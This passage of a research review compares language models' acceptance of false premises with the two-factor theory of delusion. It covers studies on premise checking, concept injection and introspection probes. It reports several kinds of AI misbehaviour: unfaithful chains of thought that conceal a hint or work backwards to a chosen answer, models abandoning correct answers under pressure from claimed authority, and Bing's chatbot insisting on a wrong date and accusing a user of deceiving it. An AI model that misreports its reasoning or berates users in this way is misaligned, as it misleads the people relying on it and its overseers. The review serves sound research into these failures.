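Apple's model gave an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions, whether it was right or wrong. A more useful check was to ask it the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies disagreed. Pandey and colleagues report that this cut confident confabulation from 75 to 3 per cent. For the method to work so well, the model must usually have invented a different answer each time, even if it always accepted the premise. Fred's belief about his wife does not change from one conversation to the next, so these answers look like confabulation without an underlying delusion.

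Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they can produce the right one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had confidently answered wrong, reworded them, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produced the correct answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a "confabulation", using the term more narrowly than usual.

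The first term comes from research on people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. Since healthy people can accept a false premise that contradicts their knowledge, one such answer from a model does not show that it has anything like a second factor.

On ordinary trivia, about 62 per cent of the models' errors were semantic illusions and 36 per cent were confabulations in this narrow sense. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say if they didn't know, confabulations fell to 4 per cent, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead. Semantic illusions, where the models could produce the right answer, barely changed, at 64 per cent.

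Kim and colleagues used a generous standard, counting knowledge as accessible after a single correct answer. In the median case, only about 13 to 17 per cent of the rewordings seem to have produced a correct answer, so some of these facts may have been only partly learned. The questions also contained no deliberate false premises.

### Telling a model to check the premise

If a model can check premises but seldom does, an instruction to check them should help. It did help o4-mini in the maths experiment by Li and colleagues. But for the prediction to hold, the model must also keep accepting true premises.

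In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this on five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, using real questions from a Reddit forum, 500 with a false presupposition and 500 without. When a model was told to check premises, it challenged sound and false ones alike, with 57 per cent false challenges. The instruction did not restore the model's judgement, so the result counts against the prediction for these models.

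When asked outright whether a question was sound, four of the five models did only a little better than guessing. They scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of sound questions from unsound ones. The fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. The confidence of the models' ordinary answers was even less useful for telling the questions apart, with scores of 0.49 to 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as other questions.

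Wagner tripled the share of challenges that were correct by giving the instruction only when a readout of the model's activations suggested a false premise. The models therefore contained some information about which premises were false, but the instruction alone did not make them use it.

### How an early error spreads

An early error can spread because each new token depends on the text before it. If an answer about church windows begins by calling glass a slow liquid, a likely next sentence explains which way the glass flows, and the one after that explains how many centuries it has been flowing. The model could still retract its first sentence at any point, but writers seldom do that in ordinary text.

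A small difference in how often the model catches the error at each step can decide whether a long answer ends up true or false. Suppose, as an invented example, that each later step has a 10 per cent chance of catching the error. The error then survives 20 steps with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the chance at each step is only 1 per cent, that probability rises to about 82 per cent.

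Models that reason at length are good at recovering from errors in mathematics. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 maths problems that nine open models could all solve. They cut off each model's correct reasoning at one of five points, inserted a disruption and had the model continue eight times. One kind of disruption was a false mathematical fact, such as the claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front.

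Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all the problems. The two strongest stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Science and logic problems gave similar results. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, recovered least well.

Madiraju's experiment seems to show the opposite. He changed a number near the end of a small model's reasoning, and the model usually failed to recover. However, it had little text left to correct the mistake. Von Recum and colleagues also chose problems that every model could solve, which made recovery more likely.

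A bigger difference between both experiments and the Sphinx questions is where the falsehood appears. In the maths experiments the original problem was sound, so a model could reread it and find the contradiction. When a user's request contains the falsehood, rereading the request only confirms it. Sathyanathan and colleagues add that factual reasoning gives a model fewer signals that something is wrong. A false statement about the Sphinx may not contradict anything else in the text, whereas a bad calculation conflicts with other numbers.

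Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped right after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which kept its content but removed much of its hesitation, the share fell to about 7 or 8 per cent. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the insertion of false facts.

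This is some of the best evidence in model output for a check that can weaken while the information stays the same. It also supports the idea that models continue what they have already written, because they kept up the assertive style of the paraphrase. However, doubt alone is not enough to prevent failure, since more than half of the failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues read contained some doubt.

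Another experiment helps distinguish a weak check from a bias toward the model's own text. Von Recum and colleagues inserted disruptions into one model's reasoning and had a different model continue it. QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3 per cent of problems when the earlier reasoning was its own and on 97 to 98 per cent when a weaker model had written it. The smallest model recovered on 65 per cent with its own reasoning and on 67 per cent with a stronger model's. Recovery depended much more on which model did the checking than on which had written the text.

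That favours a weak check as the explanation for the small model's failures. But the experiment did not label the borrowed text as someone else's, so each model received it as if it were its own earlier reasoning. A model might be more critical of a solution if told that it came from another source.

### Whether models keep an answer under challenge

To resemble a delusion, an error has to survive evidence against it. Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their earlier answers and found that the models kept confident errors more often than less confident ones. But the models were given no reason to change their answers, so this is weaker evidence of a resemblance to delusion than it may seem.

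The method also partly produces this result, because one measure of confidence was how often a model repeated its answer when sampled several times, and reconsidering is another chance to repeat it. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of trivia questions, between 20.8 and 77.8 per cent of the errors counted as "delusions", depending on the measure used. The researchers studied short answers, not the justifications for them.

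When Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each question, these confident errors became 65 to 72 per cent less common in the three models they tested. The evidence therefore prevented most of the errors, which is consistent with a lack of knowledge and is a reason not to call them delusions in the psychiatric sense.

The same researchers traced some confident errors to training. In an experiment with questions about fictional entities, each such error had on average 27 similar training questions with the same wrong answer. After they removed these near-duplicates and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers. This agrees with two of the predictions, that the content of an error follows the signal and that the error ends when the signal is gone. However, retraining is a drastic way to remove a signal, because the new model never had the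 false association.

Models also give up correct answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven switched to the wrong answer on 45 to 88 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted. In the open models, a hesitant suggestion changed the fewest answers and a claim attributed to a verified source changed the most.

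In most of the models, the verified source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert. Sycophancy therefore does not fully explain why models accept falsehoods, since it should have given the user's claim more influence. The result agrees with what Shapira and colleagues found about credible sources.

Changing an answer because of a trustworthy source may be rational. Suppose that a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and another answer 10 per cent, and a source that is right 95 per cent of the time then endorses the other answer. The source is at least 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) as likely to endorse that answer if it is true as if the model's own answer is true. The odds of the other answer against the model's own therefore rise from 1:8 to at least 19:8, and a sound reasoner would switch. So a wrong switch does not by itself prove that evaluation failed.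 A model that is nearly certain of a fact, however, should need much stronger evidence to switch.

Models' tendency to follow a source helps when the source is right, as with the passages that Xu and colleagues supplied, and does harm when it is wrong. This tendency is closer to McKay's bias towards new data than to the disregard for evidence that Coltheart and colleagues describe. The clearest exception is the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, in which falsehoods learned in training survived debate better than those given in the prompt, so whether a model keeps a falsehood seems to depend heavily on where it came from.

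### Whether the stated reasoning produces the answer

A chain of thought can show where a model went wrong only if the written steps led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same place, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models justified the chosen option in their explanations without mentioning the pattern.

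Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review this experiment and later ones in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put an explicit answer into the prompt as a hint. Models usually adopted it, though they would often have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

In one example from the review, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine equalled 0.8, and since 4/5 is 0.8, it concluded that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to find a step leading to it.

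This is much like Fred's remarks about the impostor's eyes and hands, which do not report what led to his belief. But the resemblance is only to confabulation. The hint experiments do not show that a separate check has failed, because a model could reasonably treat a supplied answer as evidence and still give a misleading account of how it reached its own answer.

Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. An explanation can leave something out and still describe part of the process correctly. The review also covers models that make a mistake in the written steps and correct it without saying so. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, to work out the perimeter. In such cases, some of the computation behind the answer must have happened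 outside the written steps.

A model's chain of thought does have some effect on its answer. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning without changing the content, its accuracy changed. Still, the chain of thought seems to be an incomplete record of how the model reaches its answer.

This makes the 240 failures harder to interpret. The small errors that Sathyanathan and colleagues found may have spread forward through the reasoning and led the models to the false conclusion. Alternatively, the models may have been set to agree from the start and made the errors because they could not justify a false claim without them, as in the trigonometry example, where the justification came after the conclusion.

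An experiment could test whether the first small error in a failed chain of thought led the model to accept the false claim, by correcting that error and having the model continue. If the model then rejected the claim, the error had mattered. If it reached the same conclusion another way, something else was producing the agreement. Many studies depend on the answer to such questions. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7 per cent rely on them as an account of how a model reasons.

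### Whether newer models do better

Many of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some are very small. Newer models appear to be better at rejecting false premises, though the improvement is uneven. BullshitBench tests how models respond to nonsensical prompts. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted such prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began objecting to more than 70 per cent of them.

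In results listed by Arena, a site that compares models, 88 model configurations clearly rejected between 2 and 91 per cent of nonsense questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the first eleven places. In Anthropic's own tests on false premises, summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

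Scores from different tests are not comparable. Two models with only about 3 billion weights confabulated on fewer than 13 per cent of the false premises in Pandey and colleagues' questions, so those premises must have been much easier to detect than the ones in BullshitBench.

The wide range within one test, from 2 to 91 per cent, is more informative. Stored knowledge alone is unlikely to explain it, so training probably affects how readily a model challenges a question. That is consistent with a separable check, but also with some developers simply training their models to object more often. A test can distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to object only if it includes sensible questions that look as odd as the nonsensical ones.

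## Experiments that read or alter a model's internal states

Researchers cannot tell from a model's text whether a flawed argument led to a false claim or came afterwards, but they might be able to tell from its activations. They can read the activations to find out what information the model contains at a given moment, and change them to find out how that information affects its output.

### Probes that predict rationalisation

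A probe is a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many examples, record the activations and label each example, for instance by whether the answer was correct. They train the probe to predict the labels, then test it on new examples. If its predictions are more accurate than chance, the activations contain information about the label, although the model may not use that information.

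Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. If a model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, they called its reasoning "motivated". If it chose that option both times, they called it "aligned", and if it kept to a different answer despite the hint, they called it "resistant". The hints were an expert's suggestion, a tag in the question's formatting, or an earlier answer that the researchers had placed in the model's own turn. The placed answers produced the most motivated reasoning.

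The researchers excluded responses that mentioned the hint. Probes that read the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted motivated responses with an AUC of 65 to 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes at this point distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all the reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

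The probes' scores support the idea that models often choose an answer and then write reasons for it, but a probe could reach these scores without detecting that choice. A model that is unsure of its own answer is more likely to follow a hint, so the probes may partly be detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features of the activations their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

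Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides stronger evidence that a model can write towards a chosen ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", which it then used as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Working towards a fixed ending is therefore an ordinary ability, and a model that works towards a false conclusion need not be malfunctioning.

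Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86 per cent of the time for two of the models, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for guessing. In one test on Qwen, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The hint seems to regain influence as the model approaches its answer, even when the reasoning never mentions it.

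The probes could recover the hint even when the model had not followed it. These cases resemble the ventromedial patients, who had the abnormal signal but no delusion. The model may have resisted the hint only because it had a stronger competing answer. Models resisted most often on algebra problems, where they could work out the solution, and followed hints more readily on common-sense questions. Bayes' theorem predicts this pattern for any reasoner with firmer prior beliefs about algebra, even one with no separate process for checking the hint.

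### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic found something closer to a check in how Claude responds to names. The researchers traced features (patterns of activity that represent a recognisable concept) and circuits (connected features that carry out a computation together). One circuit is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities switches this circuit off and the model answers. The circuit stays on for the unknown name Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

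The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features during a question about Batkin, and the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess. The same failure can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, because recognition switches off the refusal and the model makes up an answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* reports a similar mechanism, in which directions in a model's activations represent whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Pushing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. The directions came from the base model, which had not yet been trained for chat, so chat training seems to have adapted an existing recognition mechanism.

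This circuit has some of the properties that a second factor needs. It can fail while the model's stored facts stay the same, and its failure leads to false statements. It should also fail for unfamiliar names in general, not just for one person.

But the circuit acts before there is any claim to evaluate. Nothing had suggested to the model that Batkin plays chess, so the check failed without a first factor, and the result was a confabulation rather than a delusion. A test of familiarity would also not stop the story about flowing glass, because glass is a familiar subject. In Coltheart and Davies' eight-step model, the circuit's role is closer to judging whether to pursue a question than to reviewing a hypothesis against evidence. When the circuit misfires on a half-familiar name, the error resembles the misplaced signal of familiarity that theorists propose as the first factor in Frégoli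 delusion.

Models also make many errors when they have the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model had to choose between two scientists. Separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that fitted the right one. It answered both questions correctly in 76 per cent of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those. These errors made up 61 per cent of its total. The figures imply an error rate of about 40 per cent in the remaining cases, roughly twice as high as when the model knew both facts.

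Anthropic also studied a case in which a trick led Claude to start an answer that it should have refused. Some features detected the problem, but others that promote grammar and consistency kept the answer going, and the model refused only after finishing the sentence. The same mechanism could keep a model justifying a false premise until the end of a sentence, even after it has detected that the premise is false. It could not explain a whole article defending a falsehood, since the model would have a chance to correct itself after each sentence.

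Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The researchers may have found a check on names but none on premises because names are easier to trace.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Asking a model about its internal states is a poor way to study them. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Anthropic asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. This account was false, even though the answer was correct and nothing had gone wrong. Models seem to confabulate about their own workings normally, so confabulation alone is not a sign of a failed check.

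Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which concept was added to the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then added this pattern, at a chosen strength, to one layer, or stage, of the model's calculation. The prompt stayed the same, so any change in the reply came from the injection.

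In his first experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model's reply was coherent, reported a detection and named the injected concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

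Weak injections usually had no visible effect. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything, but the injection had clearly influenced its wording. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that the ocean remained calm. With strong injections, it could treat the concept as part of its surroundings, such as by reporting a faint speck of dust after an injection of "dust". This resembles an endorsement account of delusion, in which the person takes an abnormal experience at face value. But at such strengths the models also ignored the question or produced garbled text, whereas a person with a monothematic delusion can reason normally about most things.

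Several controls make it less likely that the injections simply pushed the model towards saying yes:

- The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no.
- Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections in 50 trials when it was free to discuss any concept after saying no, so it did not need to claim a detection in order to mention the concept.
- Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

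When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected one. Success therefore depended heavily on a prompt that gave the model the right explanation in advance. By comparison, nobody tells Fred that a stroke might have disconnected his response to faces.

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks substantially better than chance. Keeping the concept and the text separate is a simple form of reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived or was told from what one produced oneself.

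### The disowned word

In his experiment most relevant to the theory of delusion, Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but he wrote their replies himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

In other trials, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations for the sentence that preceded the planted reply. The model then often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for having thought of it. It stated one plausible reason confidently, but in another case it called its explanation strange and withdrew it.

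He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when he injected the matching concept, but only when he injected it in a limited range of layers. As a control, he injected a different concept to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept after the planted word, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with a record of what it was about to say. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

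This experiment produces a false belief, or something like one, together with a confabulated reason, and the content of the error depends on the injected signal. But the result fits Maher's theory better than the two-factor theory. The model has a check that normally catches the planted word. The injection leaves this check working but gives it false evidence, a record of an intention the model never had, so it is reasonable for the model to accept the word.

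The model claimed a word that someone else had written, which is also the reverse of the delusion of alien control, in which patients disown their own movements. The faulty signal alone does not explain why the belief would last in either case. To test whether the model's belief lasts, a researcher would have to tell the model that someone had planted the word and check whether it still claimed to have written it. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models defended an altered record of a user's request by inventing mistakes by the user.

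The best layer here was slightly past the middle of the model, while detection worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms. If so, a model's ability to detect one kind of disturbance is only weak evidence that it can detect another.

In his last experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it. The models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them, but the representation often stayed above its usual level when they were told not to. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer and had effectively no influence on the copied sentence. A model can therefore represent an idea without expressing it, so an acceptable answer does not prove that the model's activations contain no false idea.

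### Detection without knowledge of the content

Lindsey counted a detection only if the model also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of usable replies but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

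If the detection process had access to the concept, wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald then changed naming and detection separately. When they put the concept word into an earlier turn of the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. They conclude that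 the models detect that something is unusual and identify the concept by other means.

A first factor should determine the content of the false idea. The injections had specific content, but the models mostly reported a default answer. This is closer to Maher's account, in which the person notices something odd before looking for an explanation. The comparison is only partial, because "apple" does not explain anything. Qwen chose "apple" with 97 per cent probability when simply asked to name a word, so it may just have been giving its usual answer when it had to name something.

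Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information inside the model about which concept had been injected. They gave a smaller Qwen model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier. With the most helpful prompt, readings from a late layer identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can remain in the activations even if the detection process has no access to them. On either view, a disturbance inside a model determines what the model says about it less directly than a false premise in a prompt does.

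### A default "no" and how evidence overrides it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections to a two-stage circuit in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features push the model towards answering no. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to different kinds of disturbance, and these suppress the gates. If the suppression is strong enough, the model reports an injection. When the researchers reset the gates to their undisturbed level, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

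The circuit is absent before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Training another model, OLMo, only to imitate good answers did not produce reliable detection. Reliable detection first appeared after a stage in which OLMo learned to prefer one of two answers to the other.

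Post-training also makes models deny internal states they could report. Removing the direction in the activations that produces refusals raised Gemma's detection rate about sixfold, but also caused some false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found similar suppression in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on stored activations, and it almost always answered "no". Yet in layers near the end of the model, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent before falling sharply in the last two or three layers. Giving the model a document that explained how a model might access such stored information made its final answer much more sensitive to injections.

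| Model and condition | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after post-training, weak injection | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

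These results show that a model can contain relevant information that has almost no influence on its answer. A check on false premises might fail in this way. However, the error here is the opposite of Fred's, because the model rejects a true idea. The model is a little like the paralysed patient who denies his paralysis, although he may lack the evidence that the model has.

The explanatory document did not help every model, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Vague questions about whether some concept seemed especially salient also worked well for Qwen, even with irrelevant filler text. A single failure to report a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect it.

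### Apparent detection from a bias towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than those Lederman and Mahowald used. The model seemed to detect the strongest injections into its first layer with 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the same injections increased its tendency to say yes just as much when it was asked, for example, whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts towards "yes" for the two kinds of question were almost exactly the same size and had a correlation of 0.999.

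To avoid the bias, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. So even the small model had usable information about the injection, although its yes-or-no answers did not depend on it.

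Lindsey's control questions count against this explanation for Opus 4.1, but the evidence for the large open models is less clear. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, in one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections in those layers more often than it made either claim, so some detection seems genuine, but the raw percentages overstate it.

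A disturbance that makes a language model agree with false statements about cows and hands could also represent a weakened check on beliefs, since the two-factor theory predicts that a failure of belief evaluation would let in unrelated falsehoods. But a general tendency to say "yes" would presumably affect the model's responses to true statements as well, so it would be a poor match for a specific failure to reject false ones.

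In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), training raised a one-billion-weight Llama model's average accuracy at locating injections in the ten-sentence test from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, while its scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. This makes a separable monitoring process more plausible. But these tests measure whether a model can report a disturbance, and a model that does this well could still accept the false claims that the disturbance suggests.

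### Beliefs implanted by training

Synthetic document finetuning creates a longer-lasting disturbance than an injection because it trains the false claim into the weights. Slocum and colleagues also used probes on the model's activations to compare implanted claims with genuine knowledge. Many implanted claims looked much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained distinguishable. These claims had also fared worse in debate.

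When a model's activations no longer distinguish a false claim from true ones, the model has little information left that counts against the claim. If it defends the claim, it is either reasoning normally from a false premise or simply lacking knowledge. When the activations still distinguish the claim and the model abandons it under challenge, a check seems to be working. The strongest support for the two-factor theory would be a claim that the activations still mark as false but that the model defends against good evidence.

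Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that the training may also affect the check. If implanting the signal also weakens the model's evaluation of other claims, a researcher can't treat the two factors as independent. A control model trained on the same number of documents about an unfamiliar true fact would help show whether the falsehood or the training caused the damage.

### Recovery from a disturbance

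A model would resemble a person who has the abnormal signal without the delusion if it recovered and rejected a false idea while the injection suggesting that idea continued.

Hahami and colleagues found that later layers of Llama 3.1 8B reduce the effect of an injection, which helps explain why the model located only early injections well. This is a kind of recovery, but it works by weakening the signal, not by evaluating an idea. Similarly, a patient whose autonomic response returned to normal would no longer have the first factor.

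A few of Lindsey's examples come closer. After an injection of "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then used the word in a sentence where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and reported the injection. In the bread example, it began to justify the planted word and then withdrew the justification. In both cases the disturbance affected the output before the model corrected itself. However, these are single examples, and in the first the prompt had told the model that injections were possible.

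A fairer comparison would inject the same concept at the same strength into two versions of a model, one with a weakened check. Measuring the pattern in later layers would show whether the signal was equally strong in both. If it was, and only the version with the weakened check adopted and defended a false claim, that would be better evidence than the ventromedial patients provide, because Corlett has shown that their abnormality was probably not the one in Capgras delusion.

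### From artificial disturbances to ordinary errors

An injection can show that a change in a model's activations causes a change in its output, because everything else stays the same. Researchers can rarely keep everything else the same with patients. But an injection shows only one way to produce a false claim, and ordinary false claims may arise differently.

Models never encounter injections during training, and Lindsey warns that their responses may not reflect how they behave in natural conditions. The patterns he injected may also carry unintended meanings. Strong injections damage the output in general, so researchers have to decide which replies to count. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, so their detection rates cover only the replies that were still usable after the injection. In some of the settings they kept, most replies may have been incoherent.

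A more basic difference is that an injected concept is detectable because the activations don't fit the text, whereas a false premise produces no such mismatch. When a user asks why glass flows, the activations are normal for that question. A mechanism that detects unusual activity would probably miss the error, because finding it requires comparing the premise with stored knowledge. Good performance on injections therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a false premise.

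The most useful experiments start with errors that models ordinarily make, then intervene on whatever seems to cause them. Anthropic did this with names and found that artificially activating the "known answer" features reproduced an error that also occurs naturally. The same approach could work for false premises, since Wagner found a signal in the activations that helps to identify them. A researcher could strengthen that signal in a model that was about to justify a false premise. If the model then rejected the premise but still accepted true ones, a separable check on premises would be a good explanation. If it began to dispute everything, strengthening the signal would have achieved no more than instructing the model to object.

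## Reported cases from deployed systems

Users and companies have reported models defending false claims through long arguments, a behavior that short test questions seldom bring out. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts show that the behavior occurs, but not how often or why. People tend to share their strangest conversations, and outsiders can rarely reproduce them because companies change or withdraw the models.

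### Bing's chatbot and the year 2022

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. A Reddit user asked it where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces much of the conversation and is fairly sure the screenshots are genuine.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that a film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes a reply that contained both dates and still placed December 2022 "in the future". After the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot kept its claim about the film but changed the year, saying that the date was 12 February 2022 and that the user would have to wait about ten months.

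The false claim about the film probably came from old information. Several people had got the chatbot to output what appeared to be its instructions, according to which its own knowledge ended at some point in 2021 and it relied on web searches for anything later. An old web page announcing the film could also have misled it. But neither possibility explains why the chatbot abandoned a correct date to maintain the false claim.

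The user then mentioned that his phone showed 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus, and claimed to have reliable sources of its own, including the calendar. Later replies accused him of trying to deceive it, and the last told him to admit his mistake, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". A Microsoft spokesperson said the length or context of a conversation might cause such replies (The Jakarta Post, *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy*, 2023), and the company soon restricted the chats.

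The chatbot's claim about a virus is an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind that Gershman describes. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* reports that the chatbot gave the right date when asked directly, so it had the correct information. Its failure to use that information is the kind of lapse that the two-factor theory requires.

However, the model's tendency to continue its own text explains the episode at least as well, because quarrels in which one side never gives way are a familiar kind of text. The chatbot's hostility also seems to have had little to do with dates. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to a complaint from November 2022 about an early version of the chatbot, which had been just as rude in an argument about something else. Two-factor theorists would expect a second factor to affect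 many topics, but a habit of defending whatever one has just said would too.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

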